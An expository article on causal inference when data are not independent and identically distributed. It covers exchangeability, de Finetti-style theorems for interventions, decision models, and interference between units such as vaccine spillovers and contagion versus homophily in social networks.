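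Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about such sequences in 1931. If an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable, there is a hidden parameter, with a probability distribution of its own, such that the outcomes are i.i.d. given the parameter. For the outcomes y₁ to yₙ of n different patients,

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ P(y₁ | ψ) × … × P(yₙ | ψ) p(ψ) dψ

The integral averages over the possible values of ψ. In the clinic we started with ψ and found that the order didn't matter. The theorem lets us start instead by assuming that the order doesn't matter, and derive the integral over ψ. This suited de Finetti, who regarded an "unknown true distribution" as nonsense, according to *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025).

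The sequence has to be one that could go on forever. Suppose we draw two balls without replacement from a bag that holds one black ball and one white ball. The draws are exchangeable, and each is black with probability 1/2, but they can't both be black. No hidden parameter that makes the draws i.i.d. could produce this, because any parameter that sometimes gives black a positive chance also gives two blacks a positive chance.

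Reordering is only one way to rearrange data without changing how they arise. Rabel and Runge build their framework on such symmetries in general. In their example, a production line repeats every three steps, so shifting it by three steps leaves its model unchanged, but shuffling the steps does not.

### An intervention on one of several patients

A causal question involves at least two variables, such as treatment X and recovery Y. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) extends de Finetti's theorem to such pairs. It adds the condition that, once we know which treatments a group of patients got, the next patient's treatment gives no further information about the group's recoveries. The data then behave as if there were two independent hidden parameters, θ (theta), which governs who gets treated, and ψ (psi), which governs recovery given treatment. Because they are independent,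 learning how often the clinic treats people tells us nothing about how well its treatment works.

In a structural causal model, the background factor u determines whether a patient recovers, whereas the hidden parameter ψ determines only the patient's chance of recovery. Patients with the same ψ can therefore have different outcomes.

*Do Finetti* works out what an intervention does in such data. Suppose Ann (A) and Ben (B) are patients at the clinic, and an official has Ann treated. For i.i.d. data, we get the distribution after the intervention by dropping the factor for Ann's treatment and keeping the others:

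P(y_A | X_A = 1) × P(y_B | x_B) × P(x_B)

This is wrong if Ann and Ben share ψ, because it treats their recoveries as independent. The correct formula keeps the two recoveries together:

P(y_A, y_B | X_A = 1, x_B) × P(x_B)

If the doctors treat Ben too, the probability that both recover is 1/3, but the formula for i.i.d. data gives 1/4.

In general, for each variable in the diagram, we write the joint distribution of its values in all the units, given the values of its direct causes in all the units. We leave out of each joint distribution any values that the intervention set, then multiply the distributions together. If ψ has only one possible value, the recoveries are independent and the formula reduces to the usual one.

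### Which answers stay the same

Both formulas give the same answer about a single patient when we know nothing about the others. *Do Finetti* proves that this holds in general, and that the answer is the same for every unit in the sequence. It also proves that setting a variable for some units doesn't change the distribution for the rest. Treating Ann leaves Ben's chance of recovery at 1/2, but seeing how she does changes it.

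| Probability at the clinic | Formula for i.i.d. data | Patients share ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Ben recovers if treated | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ben recovers if treated, and Ann got the treatment with unknown result | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ben recovers if treated, and Ann recovered after treatment | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Ben recovers if treated, and 8 of 10 earlier treated patients recovered | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Ten treated patients all recover | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |

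The last column gives Ben's values as (k + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that the next treated patient recovers if k of n treated patients have recovered.

Both formulas also predict the same average number of recoveries, 50 if the clinic treats 100 people, but they predict different spreads. With independent patients, the standard deviation would be 5, so a planner could expect a number near 50. With a shared ψ, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the standard deviation is about 29.

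Ann's treatment matters to Ben's prospects only in combination with her result. If she recovered without treatment, and the recovery rate of untreated patients has nothing to do with ψ, Ben's chance under treatment stays at 1/2. In a diagram of both patients, a dashed double-headed arrow joins the two recoveries, because they share ψ. The path from Ann's treatment to Ben's recovery is

X_A → Y_A ↔ Y_B

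Two arrowheads meet at Ann's recovery, so the path is closed until we learn whether she recovered.

The formula for several units assumes that no unmeasured factor within a patient affects both treatment and recovery. *Do Finetti* leaves open how to handle such confounding and how to answer counterfactual questions in exchangeable data.

### The causal Pólya urn

The same paper uses an urn game to show how records from other units change the effect of an intervention. The urn has a left and a right compartment, each starting with one black ball and three white ones. In every round, somebody draws a ball at random from each compartment and hides both from the experimenter. A mechanism then reports X = 1 if the left ball is black, and Y = 1 if the two balls have different colours, so the experimenter can work out both colours. The balls go back, and the experimenter adds to each compartment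 another ball of the colour drawn from it, which makes that colour more likely to come up again.

Suppose the first round gives X = 0 and Y = 0, so both balls were white. In the second round, somebody secretly replaces the left ball with a white one, which is do(X = 0). Y will then be 0 if the right ball is also white, which has probability 0.8 because the right compartment now has four white balls out of five. The formula for i.i.d. data does not use the first round and gives 0.75.

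With a longer record, the difference can be large. Suppose X = 1 and Y = 0 in 16 rounds in a row, so both balls were black each time. The right compartment now has 17 black balls and 3 white ones. If somebody swaps in a white ball on the left, Y will be 1 with probability 85%. Without the record, that probability would be 25%.

The probability of any record depends only on how often each colour came up on each side. The rounds are therefore exchangeable, and an observer could just as well suppose that each compartment had a fixed but unknown share of black balls from the start. Both descriptions give every record the same probability, but they differ on the effects of interventions. If the shares were fixed, swapping a ball in one round could not affect the next. In the urn, the experimenter sees X = 0 after a first-round swap and adds a white ball on the left, which lowers the chance of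 X = 1 in the second round from 1/4 to 1/5. So the theorem that an intervention on one unit leaves the others alone holds for fixed shares but not for the urn, and one cannot infer from exchangeable records that units have no causal links.

*Do Finetti* also tests its formula in simulations with fixed shares. Each simulated group had its own values of θ and ψ and contributed two pairs of X and Y. The usual formula never reached the right answer, even with the correct diagram and unlimited data, while the new method's error fell almost to zero. The simulated data satisfied all the method's assumptions, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real data satisfy those assumptions.

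The method also found the direction of the arrow, which is impossible with i.i.d. pairs without further assumptions. Suppose symptoms cause diagnoses, and each hospital has its own mix of symptoms and its own way of diagnosing them. Once we know a patient's symptom, the symptom of another patient at the same hospital tells us nothing more about the first patient's diagnosis. This is usually false if we swap symptom and diagnosis, because a hospital's mix of diagnoses depends on both its mix of symptoms and its way of diagnosing them. A researcher can therefore test which direction fits. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* that, for two variables, it is enough if only one of these two parameters varies between hospitals.

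### Unknown parameters and varying parameters

So far, ψ has been an unknown number. That could mean there is a single recovery rate that we haven't learned yet, or that there are many clinics with different rates.

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, use two urns to distinguish whether a hidden parameter exists from whether we know its value. Suppose 90% of the balls in one urn are black and 10% in the other. A fair coin decides which urn we draw from, and we put the ball back each time.

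| How the coin works | Chance that the first ball is black | Chance that the second is black if the first was |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed before every draw, result hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tossed once at the start, result hidden | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Tossed once, and we know it chose the mostly black urn | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The draws are dependent only because a single hidden toss chose the urn for all of them. If we know which urn it is, earlier draws give no further information about later ones. If we toss the coin again before each draw, every ball still comes from a hidden urn, but earlier balls give no information about which one.

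Suppose a single clinic has a recovery rate of 0.7 that nobody knows. The assumption that ψ could equally well be anything from 0 to 1 describes our ignorance, and no data could show whether it was right. After 700 recoveries among 1,000 treated patients, the rule gives 701/1,002, or about 0.7, for the next patient. A researcher who assumed i.i.d. patients would also estimate 0.7 from these results rather than keep using 1/2, so the two approaches differ noticeably only while there are few patients.

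If there are thousands of clinics, with recovery rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of all treated patients in the pooled records recover, and a million more records won't change that. The figure of 1/2 is correct for a patient at a clinic we know nothing about, but too low for a patient at a clinic where we have just seen somebody recover.

Here the spread is a fact that researchers can measure by taking the first two treated patients at every clinic and counting how often both recover. Both would recover at a third of clinics if the rates are evenly spread, and at a quarter if every clinic has a rate of 1/2. One patient per clinic wouldn't be enough, because half of those patients would recover in either case. The test for the direction of an arrow also needs many groups. Brogueira and Figueiredo point out that a single exchangeable sequence isn't enough, since it contains only one value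 of each variable.

In a standard collection of 108 cause-and-effect datasets, such as the altitude and temperature of cities, 74.4% were judged to be better described as exchangeable than as i.i.d. The criterion was whether the data involve hidden variables with an unknown distribution. The percentage doesn't show how many of the datasets contain groups that differ from one another.

### Treating the group as the unit

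When groups differ, the do-calculus can still be useful if we treat each group as a unit. *Scalable and Versatile Identification for Hierarchical Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes a method by Weinstein and Blei for data such as pupils within school classes. The method adds a variable to the diagram for each mechanism inside a class, such as how teachers assign a treatment or how pupils respond to it. The result is an ordinary diagram whose units are classes, and the usual rules apply to it.

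Here is an invented example of why this helps. Half of all clinics are well staffed and treat 80% of their patients. In these clinics, 80% of treated patients and 70% of untreated patients recover. The other clinics are short-staffed and treat 20% of their patients. There, 40% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients recover. All clinics have the same number of patients, and each clinic assigns treatment at random.

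In the pooled records, 72% of treated patients recover, compared with 38% of untreated ones. The difference is 34 percentage points, but the effect in every clinic is 10 points. The condition in *Causal de Finetti* fails here because clinics that treat more patients also have better recovery rates. A researcher who computes both rates for each clinic and then averages over the clinics gets 60% with treatment and 50% without it. The researcher doesn't need a record of the staffing, but does need enough treated and untreated patients in each clinic to estimate its rates.

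To predict the effect of an intervention in a new clinic, we also need a model of how the effect varies between clinics. The even spread of ψ from 0 to 1 is one such model. *Hierarchical Causal Structure Learning* (2025) learns diagrams from grouped data in which the strength and shape of an effect can differ between groups. It notes that predicting an intervention in an unseen group would require this kind of additional model.

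### Acting on other people's records

We can also do these calculations without special rules for interventions. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) draws the causal diagram once for the recorded data and once for the world after the intervention, where the treatment has no arrows into it. The two copies share their hidden parameters, except those that govern the treatment. We can then use ordinary probability to infer the effect from the recorded data. *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019) concludes that this method gives the same solutions as the do-calculus. In the clinic example, it shows that Ann's recovery raises Ben's chance to 2/3.

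When we share a parameter between the two copies, we assume that the outcome of our action will come about in the same way as the recorded outcomes did. Johnston and colleagues ask when a person is justified in assuming this about their own action.

In their example, an author who wants to sell as many copies as possible is choosing between writing a science fiction novel and a romance. The author has a large dataset of books with three variables: sales in the first year, the genre as judged by the bookseller, and the average sales of the writer's earlier books. A method for learning causal diagrams has found that genre affects sales, with no confounding after conditioning on the writer's earlier sales. Among writers whose earlier books sold as well as the author's, romances sell better. If choosing to write a romance is the same as do(genre = romance), the author should write one.

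But "genre = romance" is an event that happens when the bookseller classifies the finished book, and it can happen in many ways. The author may have written science fiction for years and know little about romance. Or the author could get the bookseller's software to label a book a romance even though any reader would call it science fiction. The dataset probably has few books of either kind, and the diagram has only one variable for genre, so it can't distinguish these books from other romances.

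To avoid assuming the answer, Johnston and colleagues start with a "decision model", which assigns each available option a probability distribution over outcomes and assumes nothing about causes. They then look for conditions under which the options can be treated as interventions.

### Identical responses

The first condition is called conditionally independent and identical responses. Under it, an unknown function gives the distribution of sales for each genre and each record of earlier sales. The function is the same for every book in the dataset and for the author's next book, whatever the author does. Once we know the function, the other books give no further information about how the next one will sell. In the clinic, ψ is this function, and under this condition it would also apply to a patient whose treatment we choose ourselves.

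If the author accepts this condition, the choice is easy, because setting out to write a romance makes the bookseller more likely to classify the book as one, and romances sell better for writers with this record. The condition is reasonable for things built to behave regularly, such as a light switch or a piece of code. Johnston and colleagues don't think it is generally reasonable for book sales or human health.

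De Finetti replaced the assumption of a true parameter with a judgement that the order of observations doesn't matter, and they look for a similar replacement here. The obvious candidate is too strong. It says that swapping two units, each with its input (the genre) and its output (the sales), makes no difference. Another of their examples shows the problem. A machine has two arms, one that always pays $100 and one that pays nothing. We see which arm each of two people pulls, but not what they win. The first knows which arm pays, and the second is guessing. If the first pulls the left arm, we know that the second will win nothing on the right arm. If the second pulls the left arm, we learn nothing about which arm pays, and the first is still certain to win if they pull the right arm. The machine works the same way for both people, but we can't swap them, because we can learn which arm pays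 only from the first person's choice.

The symmetry they settle on, input-output contractibility, avoids this by first supposing that we know some further variable, such as which arm pays. Given that variable, two things must hold:

- Swapping units makes no difference.
- One unit's output doesn't depend on the inputs of other units.

The second requirement rules out cases like inflation, where giving $100 to one person makes them richer, but giving it to everyone does much less for each person. Johnston and colleagues prove that a decision model has this symmetry exactly when it has identical responses, provided that every input occurs infinitely often and the inputs don't respond to earlier outputs. Authors who switch to a genre because it has been selling well would break the last condition, and extending the theorem to such cases is still an open question.

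The theorem makes the assumption of identical responses less plausible. Under that assumption, with enough records, the author's forecast doesn't depend on which books the records come from. Suppose the author has written 1,000 books and seen how each sold. If the assumption held, that experience would be no help in predicting the next book's sales once the dataset of strangers' books was large enough. Most people would expect the author's own books to be the better guide. Researchers likewise don't treat an experiment and a set of observational records as interchangeable, and often run the experiment to find out whether the records were misleading.

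### Actions that have been taken before

Johnston and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, which they call precedent. They assume that somebody has already done anything the author can do, in the same circumstances, and that the results are in the data. The data don't show which books those are. For example, some romances in the dataset are by science fiction writers new to the genre, but no column marks them. Formally, a hidden variable E represents the circumstances, and sales depend on genre and E in the same way for every book. Any combination of genre and E that the author could bring about must also occur in the data.

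The author can't learn from precedent alone how romances by newcomers sell. The remaining information comes from groups. In another of their examples, a person wants to know how losing weight would affect their risk of dying. The data cover people who went to dieticians, sports coaches, family doctors or weight-loss surgeons, or to nobody. The data include each person's body mass index (BMI) and whether they later died, but not the method each person used.

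Pearl holds that a model can't predict an action's effect unless we specify which variables the action affects, and how. Johnston and colleagues find this too strict. A new diet also changes which supermarket aisles a person walks down, but we can conclude that losing weight is healthy without ruling out the relevance of every such change. Johnston and colleagues instead look at whether the groups differ.

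Suppose that, among people with the same BMI, 10% of dieters and 20% of surgery patients die. If 90% of the dieticians' clients dieted and 10% had surgery, 11% die. If 10% of the surgeons' clients dieted and 90% had surgery, 19% die. A difference between the methods would therefore usually make the two groups' death rates differ. If people with the same BMI have the same death rate whichever professional they went to, the method probably doesn't matter.

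This inference can fail in two ways. Nearly everyone may have dieted, whomever they went to, so the groups couldn't differ. Or two differences may cancel out, for example if surgery is riskier but the surgeons' clients were healthier by exactly enough to offset the risk. The theorem therefore also assumes that hidden proportions are not tuned to cancel each other. If E did affect the outcome, equal rates across groups would impose an equation on the proportions in each group, and proportions drawn from a smooth distribution satisfy such an equation with probability zero. Johnston and colleagues prove that, given precedent, no fine-tuning and equal outcomes across groups, the responses to BMI alone are identical. The person may then treat a change in their own BMI as an intervention of the kind that the diagram describes.

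The author could try the same test, grouping the books by writer. If books of the same genre sell equally well whoever wrote them, a writer's experience in the genre seems not to matter. But the test can only detect circumstances that vary between the groups. Suppose sales also depend on how much the publisher spends on advertising, and that this spending is unrelated to writer or genre in the dataset. Sales would still be the same for every writer within a genre, and precedent would hold, because the dataset contains books with small advertising budgets. Yet if this author's publisher spends little on romances, the new book will sell worse than the records suggest. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of when a suitable E exists.

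Real data can also show only that groups are approximately equal, while the theorem requires exact equality. Approximate equality can arise by accident, especially in systems with many causal connections. One suggested test is to find topics with both observational records and reliable experiments, pick out the cases where the groups are approximately equal, and check whether the records predicted the experimental results.

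## Units that affect one another

At the clinic, Ann's recovery was evidence about Ben, but her treatment had no effect on his health. If the disease were infectious, her treatment could affect him, because a patient who doesn't catch the disease can't pass it on. Such interference between units also occurs outside medicine. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, gives the example of advertisements for designer clothes that increase sales to teenagers who never saw the advertisements.

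### One vaccine, several effects

Take households of two people, with these invented risks of catching flu over a winter:

| Who is vaccinated | A person's risk of infection |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 |
| Only the partner | 0.20 |
| Only the person | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.05 |

P(infection | do(vaccination)) has no single value here. It is 0.10 if the partner is unvaccinated, 0.05 if the partner is vaccinated, and 0.075 if the partner tosses a coin. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, make the same point about potential outcomes: Y_1(u) is not well defined under interference, because it specifies only one person's treatment. The notation has to specify everyone's. A household of two has four possible treatment assignments, and n people with a yes-or-no treatment have 2^n. For 33 people that is about 8.6 billion, and we observe outcomes under only one of them.

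Suppose a trial vaccinates each person or not by coin flip. Half of each group then has a vaccinated partner, so the average risk is (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075 for vaccinated people and (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30 for unvaccinated people, a difference of 0.225. But vaccinating everyone instead of no one would cut the risk from 0.40 to 0.05, a difference of 0.35. The trial's difference is smaller partly because half of its unvaccinated people already benefit from their partner's vaccination.

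A larger trial would give 0.225 again, but a trial that vaccinated 90% of people would give 0.22 − 0.055 = 0.165, even with the same vaccine and the same kind of households.

### Randomising twice

In 2008 the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects that compare policies for a whole group as well as treatments for a person. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates them for vaccines. In the households, let one policy be to vaccinate nobody and the other to toss a coin for each person:

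| Effect | Who is compared | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Unvaccinated and vaccinated people, both under the coin-toss policy | 0.30 − 0.075 = 0.225 |
| Spillover (indirect) | Unvaccinated people under each policy | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Total | Unvaccinated people where nobody gets the vaccine, and vaccinated people under the coin-toss policy | 0.40 − 0.075 = 0.325 |
| Overall | Everybody under each policy | 0.40 − 0.1875 = 0.2125 |

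The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects. A planner choosing between the two policies needs the overall effect, which counts both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The 0.35 is the overall effect of vaccinating everyone.

An ordinary trial within one group can't measure the spillover effect, because it has no group where nobody got the vaccine. Two-stage randomisation provides such a group by randomly assigning whole groups to policies, and then randomly assigning people within each group to treatment or no treatment as the policy requires. Comparing groups gives the spillover, total and overall effects, and comparing people within a group gives the direct effect.

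A trial in Honduras, described in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, used this design. The researchers first randomised the share of households in each village that would get the intervention, and then randomised which households got it. They assumed that villages did not affect one another, and that only the share of treated households in a village mattered, not which households were treated.

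*Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that researchers rarely conduct such trials or have reason to. The design also needs groups that don't overlap. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* points out that if each person's group consists of their direct contacts, the same person belongs to several groups, which might have different policies.

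### Drawing the whole household

Ogburn and VanderWeele remedy this by drawing a diagram of everyone who can affect one another. If V_1 and V_2 are the partners' vaccinations and I_1 and I_2 their infections, arrows run from each vaccination to both infections. The intervention do(V_1 = 1) means vaccinating one partner while the other's vaccination still depends on its usual causes, and do(V_1 = 1, V_2 = 1) means vaccinating both.

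The rules of the do-calculus apply unchanged, because they don't require the variables to belong to one person. In the coin-flip trial, Rule 2 gives

P(i_1 | do(v_1), do(v_2)) = P(i_1 | v_1, v_2)

If the researchers recorded who lives with whom, they can therefore estimate all four risks in the first table, and so the 0.35.

Without randomisation, the household diagram also shows what to adjust for. Suppose older people are more likely to get vaccinated, and also more likely to catch flu and bring it home. Then the partner's age confounds the effect of the partner's vaccination through the path

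V_2 ← partner's age → I_1

Adjusting for the person's own age leaves this path open. As Ogburn and VanderWeele stress, we need to adjust for the partner's age even if each person's vaccination depends only on their own age. A diagram of one person would not include the partner's age.

Ogburn and VanderWeele also distinguish three ways in which interference can arise. One person's treatment may affect another directly, as when someone who gets dietary advice cooks healthier meals for the family. The effect may spread by contagion, as when a vaccine stops one person from catching flu and passing it on. Or the treatment may be a place in a group, such as a school class, where the other members affect each person's outcome.

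Either partner may infect the other, but arrows in both directions between I_1 and I_2 would form a cycle. We can avoid this by giving each person a separate variable for every day, with arrows from one partner's health today to the other's tomorrow. If researchers know only who had flu by the end of the winter, the daily history becomes a hidden common cause of I_1 and I_2, which we represent with a dashed arrow between them. Omitting that arrow would assume that the partners' infections are independent given who is vaccinated.

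A vaccine can also protect the vaccinated person's partner in two ways, by preventing infection and by making an infected person less infectious. Suppose one partner never leaves home and can catch flu only from the other. Without the vaccine, the partner who goes out has a 40% chance of infection and, if infected, a 50% chance of passing it on. With the vaccine, these chances are 10% and 20%. The risk to the partner at home falls from 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. To split this reduction, we imagine someone who catches flu as rarely as a vaccinated person but spreads it as easily as an unvaccinated one, which gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Of the 0.18 reduction, 0.15 then comes from fewer infections and 0.03 from lower infectiousness.

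No trial of the vaccine contains such a person, so the split requires more assumptions than the 0.18 does. One is that nothing unmeasured affects both partners' infections. Ogburn and VanderWeele show that if the partner at home could also catch flu elsewhere, the date of the first infection would matter too, because an early case leaves more of the winter for the infection to spread. They suggest following every household for the same number of days after its first case.

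All these formulas use probabilities such as P(i_1, i_2 | v_1, v_2), which researchers estimate from many households. The sample size is the number of households, so a thousand people in 500 separate pairs provide 500 observations. If those people all belong to one connected social network, they provide only one observation. The do-calculus may still give a formula for the whole network, but researchers cannot estimate its probabilities from proportions in the data.

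### Making one network repeat itself

To learn from a single network, researchers need some part of it to repeat many times. The simplest assumption, called partial interference, is that the network consists of separate groups that don't affect one another. This is plausible for distant villages and less so for school classes that share a playground.

Even a few missed links can matter. In some trials, researchers recruit people and ask each to bring in some of their contacts. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* (2026) examines what happens if the recorded network lacks some links between the resulting groups. In our households, suppose that a quarter of the people recorded as having no vaccinated contact actually live with one. The whole group's risk would be 0.35 instead of 0.40, and the benefit of having a vaccinated partner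 would appear to be 0.15 instead of 0.20.

If the groups aren't separate, a researcher can summarise the assignment of treatments to everyone by the part that affects each person. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) calls the rule for doing this an exposure mapping. A person's exposure might be "untreated, with at least one treated friend". Two assignments that give a person the same exposure must also give that person the same outcome.

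The usual assumption of no interference is the special case where a person's exposure depends only on their own treatment. At the other extreme, every assignment of treatments could count as a different exposure for every person, but then no exposure would occur twice and there would be nothing to average. The researcher has to choose a definition of exposure between these extremes, based on knowledge of the subject.

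Suppose a coin flip decides whether each person is treated. The chance of being untreated with no treated friends is 1/4 for someone with one friend and 1/64 for someone with five. People with this exposure will mostly have few friends, and may differ from others for that reason. Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each person by one over their probability of the exposure, so 4 and 64 for these two people. Researchers who ran the randomisation know these probabilities exactly. People with no friends can never have a treated friend, so comparisons that involve having one must leave them out.

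Aronow and Samii applied the method to an experiment in which researchers picked schools at random to host an anti-conflict programme, then picked pupils within those schools to take part. The experiment was designed to test whether the programme also changed the behaviour of the participants' friends.

An exposure can define an effect even if it leaves out something that matters. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) separates this use of an exposure from the assumption that nothing else about the assignment matters. In the households, the difference of 0.225 correctly measures the effect of one's own vaccine, averaged over the partners' assignments in the trial. It is wrong only if someone assumes that partners don't matter and uses it to predict the result of vaccinating everyone.

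A correct exposure effect can also mislead a policymaker. *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) uses a model in which each treated neighbour changes a person's outcome by an amount that is fixed for that person but can differ between people. As an invented example, suppose half of the people have one neighbour and gain 3 points if that neighbour is treated, while the other half have nine neighbours and lose 1 point for each who is treated. Having one treated neighbour instead of none raises outcomes by (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point on average. But if everybody is treated, the spillover is 3 points for the first half and −9 for the second, an average loss of 3 points.

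### Formulas for connected units

Limits on who affects whom can be enough to identify causal effects even when a network has no separate groups. In *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects from Dependent Data*, Sherman and Shpitser (2019) study such limits when there is also hidden confounding. Their example is a social network in which users share fake news. The time users spend online affects how active they and their friends are, and this activity affects what they share. An undirected line between two friends' activity levels represents their influence on each other, which continues until the levels settle. Some unrecorded trait may affect both time online and sharing.

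This resembles Pearl's smoking example, with network activity in place of tar. For two users who spend times a_1 and a_2 online and have activity levels m_1 and m_2, the chance that the second shares an article is, leaving out recorded traits,

P(y_2 | do(a_1, a_2)) = Σ_{m_1, m_2} P(m_1, m_2 | a_1, a_2) Σ_{a_2′} P(y_2 | a_1, a_2′, m_2) P(a_2′)

The main difference from the front-door formula is that the two users' activity levels share one factor, because they settle jointly. Sherman and Shpitser prove that their algorithm finds a formula like this for such diagrams whenever one exists. However, no hidden variable may directly affect the activity levels, so the result doesn't cover cases where an unrecorded trait makes a user more active.

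A formula for 2,000 connected users contains the joint distribution of their 2,000 activity levels, and the data provide one draw from it. Sherman and Shpitser estimate this distribution by assuming that, once we know what a user's friends are doing, the rest of the network gives no further information about that user. If the same rule links every user to their friends, one network contains many examples of the rule. They tested this on simulated networks in which everyone had three friends. The true effect was about −0.45, and the average error of their two estimators was never more than 0.024. With 2,000 users instead of 400, the estimates varied about half as much. They note that the theory of how such estimates behave in large networks is still incomplete.

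Researchers may also want to know when they can safely ignore connections. Zhang, Mohan and Pearl (2022), in *Causal Inference with Non-IID Data using Linear Graphical Models*, answer this for linear models. They want the effect that a unit's treatment would have on its own outcome if every unit were isolated. Suppose treatments are independent draws and nothing within a unit confounds treatment and outcome. Then the usual estimate, the slope from a regression of outcome on treatment, can be biased in only two ways:

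- An open path connects one unit's treatment to another unit's outcome.
- An open path leaves a unit's treatment, passes through another unit and returns to the first unit's outcome.

Other interactions don't bias the estimate. For example, the estimate is still correct if my partner's age affects my infection but is unrelated to anyone's vaccination.

Their formula also gives the size of the bias. Suppose a person's outcome is 2 times their own treatment plus 0.5 times their partner's, plus noise. With n people in pairs, the estimate is on average 0.5/(n − 1) below the true value of 2, or about 0.0005 for 1,000 people. Treated and untreated people have treated partners almost equally often, so the spillover nearly cancels. But if each person's treatment raised everyone else's outcome by 0.5, the estimate would average 1.5 for any n, because untreated people would get spillover from one more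 treated person than treated people would.

Paths that return to the same person don't cancel either. If my treatment raises my partner's outcome by 0.4, and each point of my partner's outcome raises mine by 0.3, my outcome rises by an extra 0.12. Zhang and colleagues count this as bias because it would disappear if I were isolated from my partner. Someone who will keep living with their partner might well want to include it in the treatment's effect.

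Zhang and colleagues remove the bias by selecting a subset of units with no such paths between them, such as one person from each household, and they give a fast algorithm for selecting it. People in the subset may still interact in ways that don't cause bias. The algorithm requires knowing who interacts with whom. The additive model also doesn't fit our flu example, where vaccination lowers a person's risk by 0.30 if the partner is unvaccinated but only by 0.15 if the partner is vaccinated.

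Rabel and Runge's 2026 framework requires neither separate groups nor linear equations. It attaches to each mechanism a list of the data points where it operates and a symmetry that maps one of them to another. On a long street, for example, each household's risk might depend in the same way on its own vaccinations and on those next door. Moving one house along leaves the mechanism unchanged, so every house provides another observation of it, even though infections can travel the length of the street. Researchers could estimate the mechanism from all the houses and link copies of it together to predict the effect of vaccinating every third house. Rabel and Runge give an algorithm for such derivations, but leave open whether it finds every possible answer when data aren't i.i.d. They also take the symmetries as given, so a researcher has to know that the mechanism is the same at every house.

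### Contagion or similar friends?

People often take up a habit after their friends do. The friends may have influenced them, or people may choose friends who resemble them (homophily). Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that we can't in general tell influence from homophily using observational records if the resemblance involves a trait that nobody recorded.

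They use the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Suppose Joey jumps one week and Ian the next. A taste for thrills, which nobody has recorded, affects both jumping and the choice of friends:

Joey jumps ← Joey's taste → friendship ← Ian's taste → Ian jumps

Two arrowheads meet at friendship, so a study that includes only pairs of friends opens this path, just as admission to the ward connected flu and broken legs. Joey's jump suggests that Joey likes thrills and, because they are friends, that Ian does too.

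In one invented model, half of people like thrills and jump with probability 0.8 in any week, while the others jump with probability 0.2. People befriend only those who share their taste, and nobody influences anybody. In a second invented model, everyone has the same tastes. Joey tosses a coin each week to decide whether to jump. Ian copies what Joey did the week before with probability 0.36 and otherwise tosses a coin too.

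| Chance that Ian jumps this week | Similar friends | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Joey jumped last week | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Joey did not jump last week | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Somebody restrained Joey last week | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Records of those two weeks fit both models equally well, but restraining Joey protects Ian only in the second. A longer record would distinguish the two models, because Ian's own earlier jumps predict his later ones only in the first. In general, though, Shalizi and Thomas show that neither taking past behaviour into account nor assuming that all the relationships are linear blocks the path.

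Shalizi and Thomas also examine Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler's 2007 argument that obesity spreads between friends. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while a shared cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both equally. So if Joey's past weight predicts Ian's weight better than Ian's past weight predicts Joey's, this seems to point to influence. But they found the same kind of difference in a simulated network with no influence at all. It can arise when people named as friends differ systematically in the hidden trait from those who name them, and the relationship between the trait and the outcome changes with the level of the trait.

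Recording more traits blocks the path only if they include either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that affect friendship. One large study of how an online service spread matched users on 46 recorded characteristics, but the effect of any unrecorded trait that influenced both friendship and adoption would still have been counted as contagion. Another approach is to find a third person who resembles Ian as much as Joey does but could not have influenced Ian. If Ian's behaviour follows Joey's more closely than it follows the third person's, the difference is presumably due to influence.

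Shalizi and Thomas found that imitation can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait such as age or religion. When people mostly have similar friends, imitation can make the trait predict a habit it doesn't cause.

### Is the assumption of no interference necessary?

In a 2026 talk, the epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman argued that the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which includes the assumption of no interference, is "mostly not necessary for valid causal estimation and inference most of the time", because spillovers are no longer hard to model. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes Spiegelman in a blog post, *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, and agrees. Gelman describes untangling spillovers as an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data alone don't single out an answer, but thinks Bayesian inference with reasonable prior assumptions can solve it.

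The household trial supports Spiegelman, because a researcher who records each partner's vaccination can estimate the 0.35 without assuming that partners don't affect each other. Zhang and colleagues' result for pairs is stronger support, since even a researcher who ignores the spillover can estimate the effect of a person's own treatment almost exactly.

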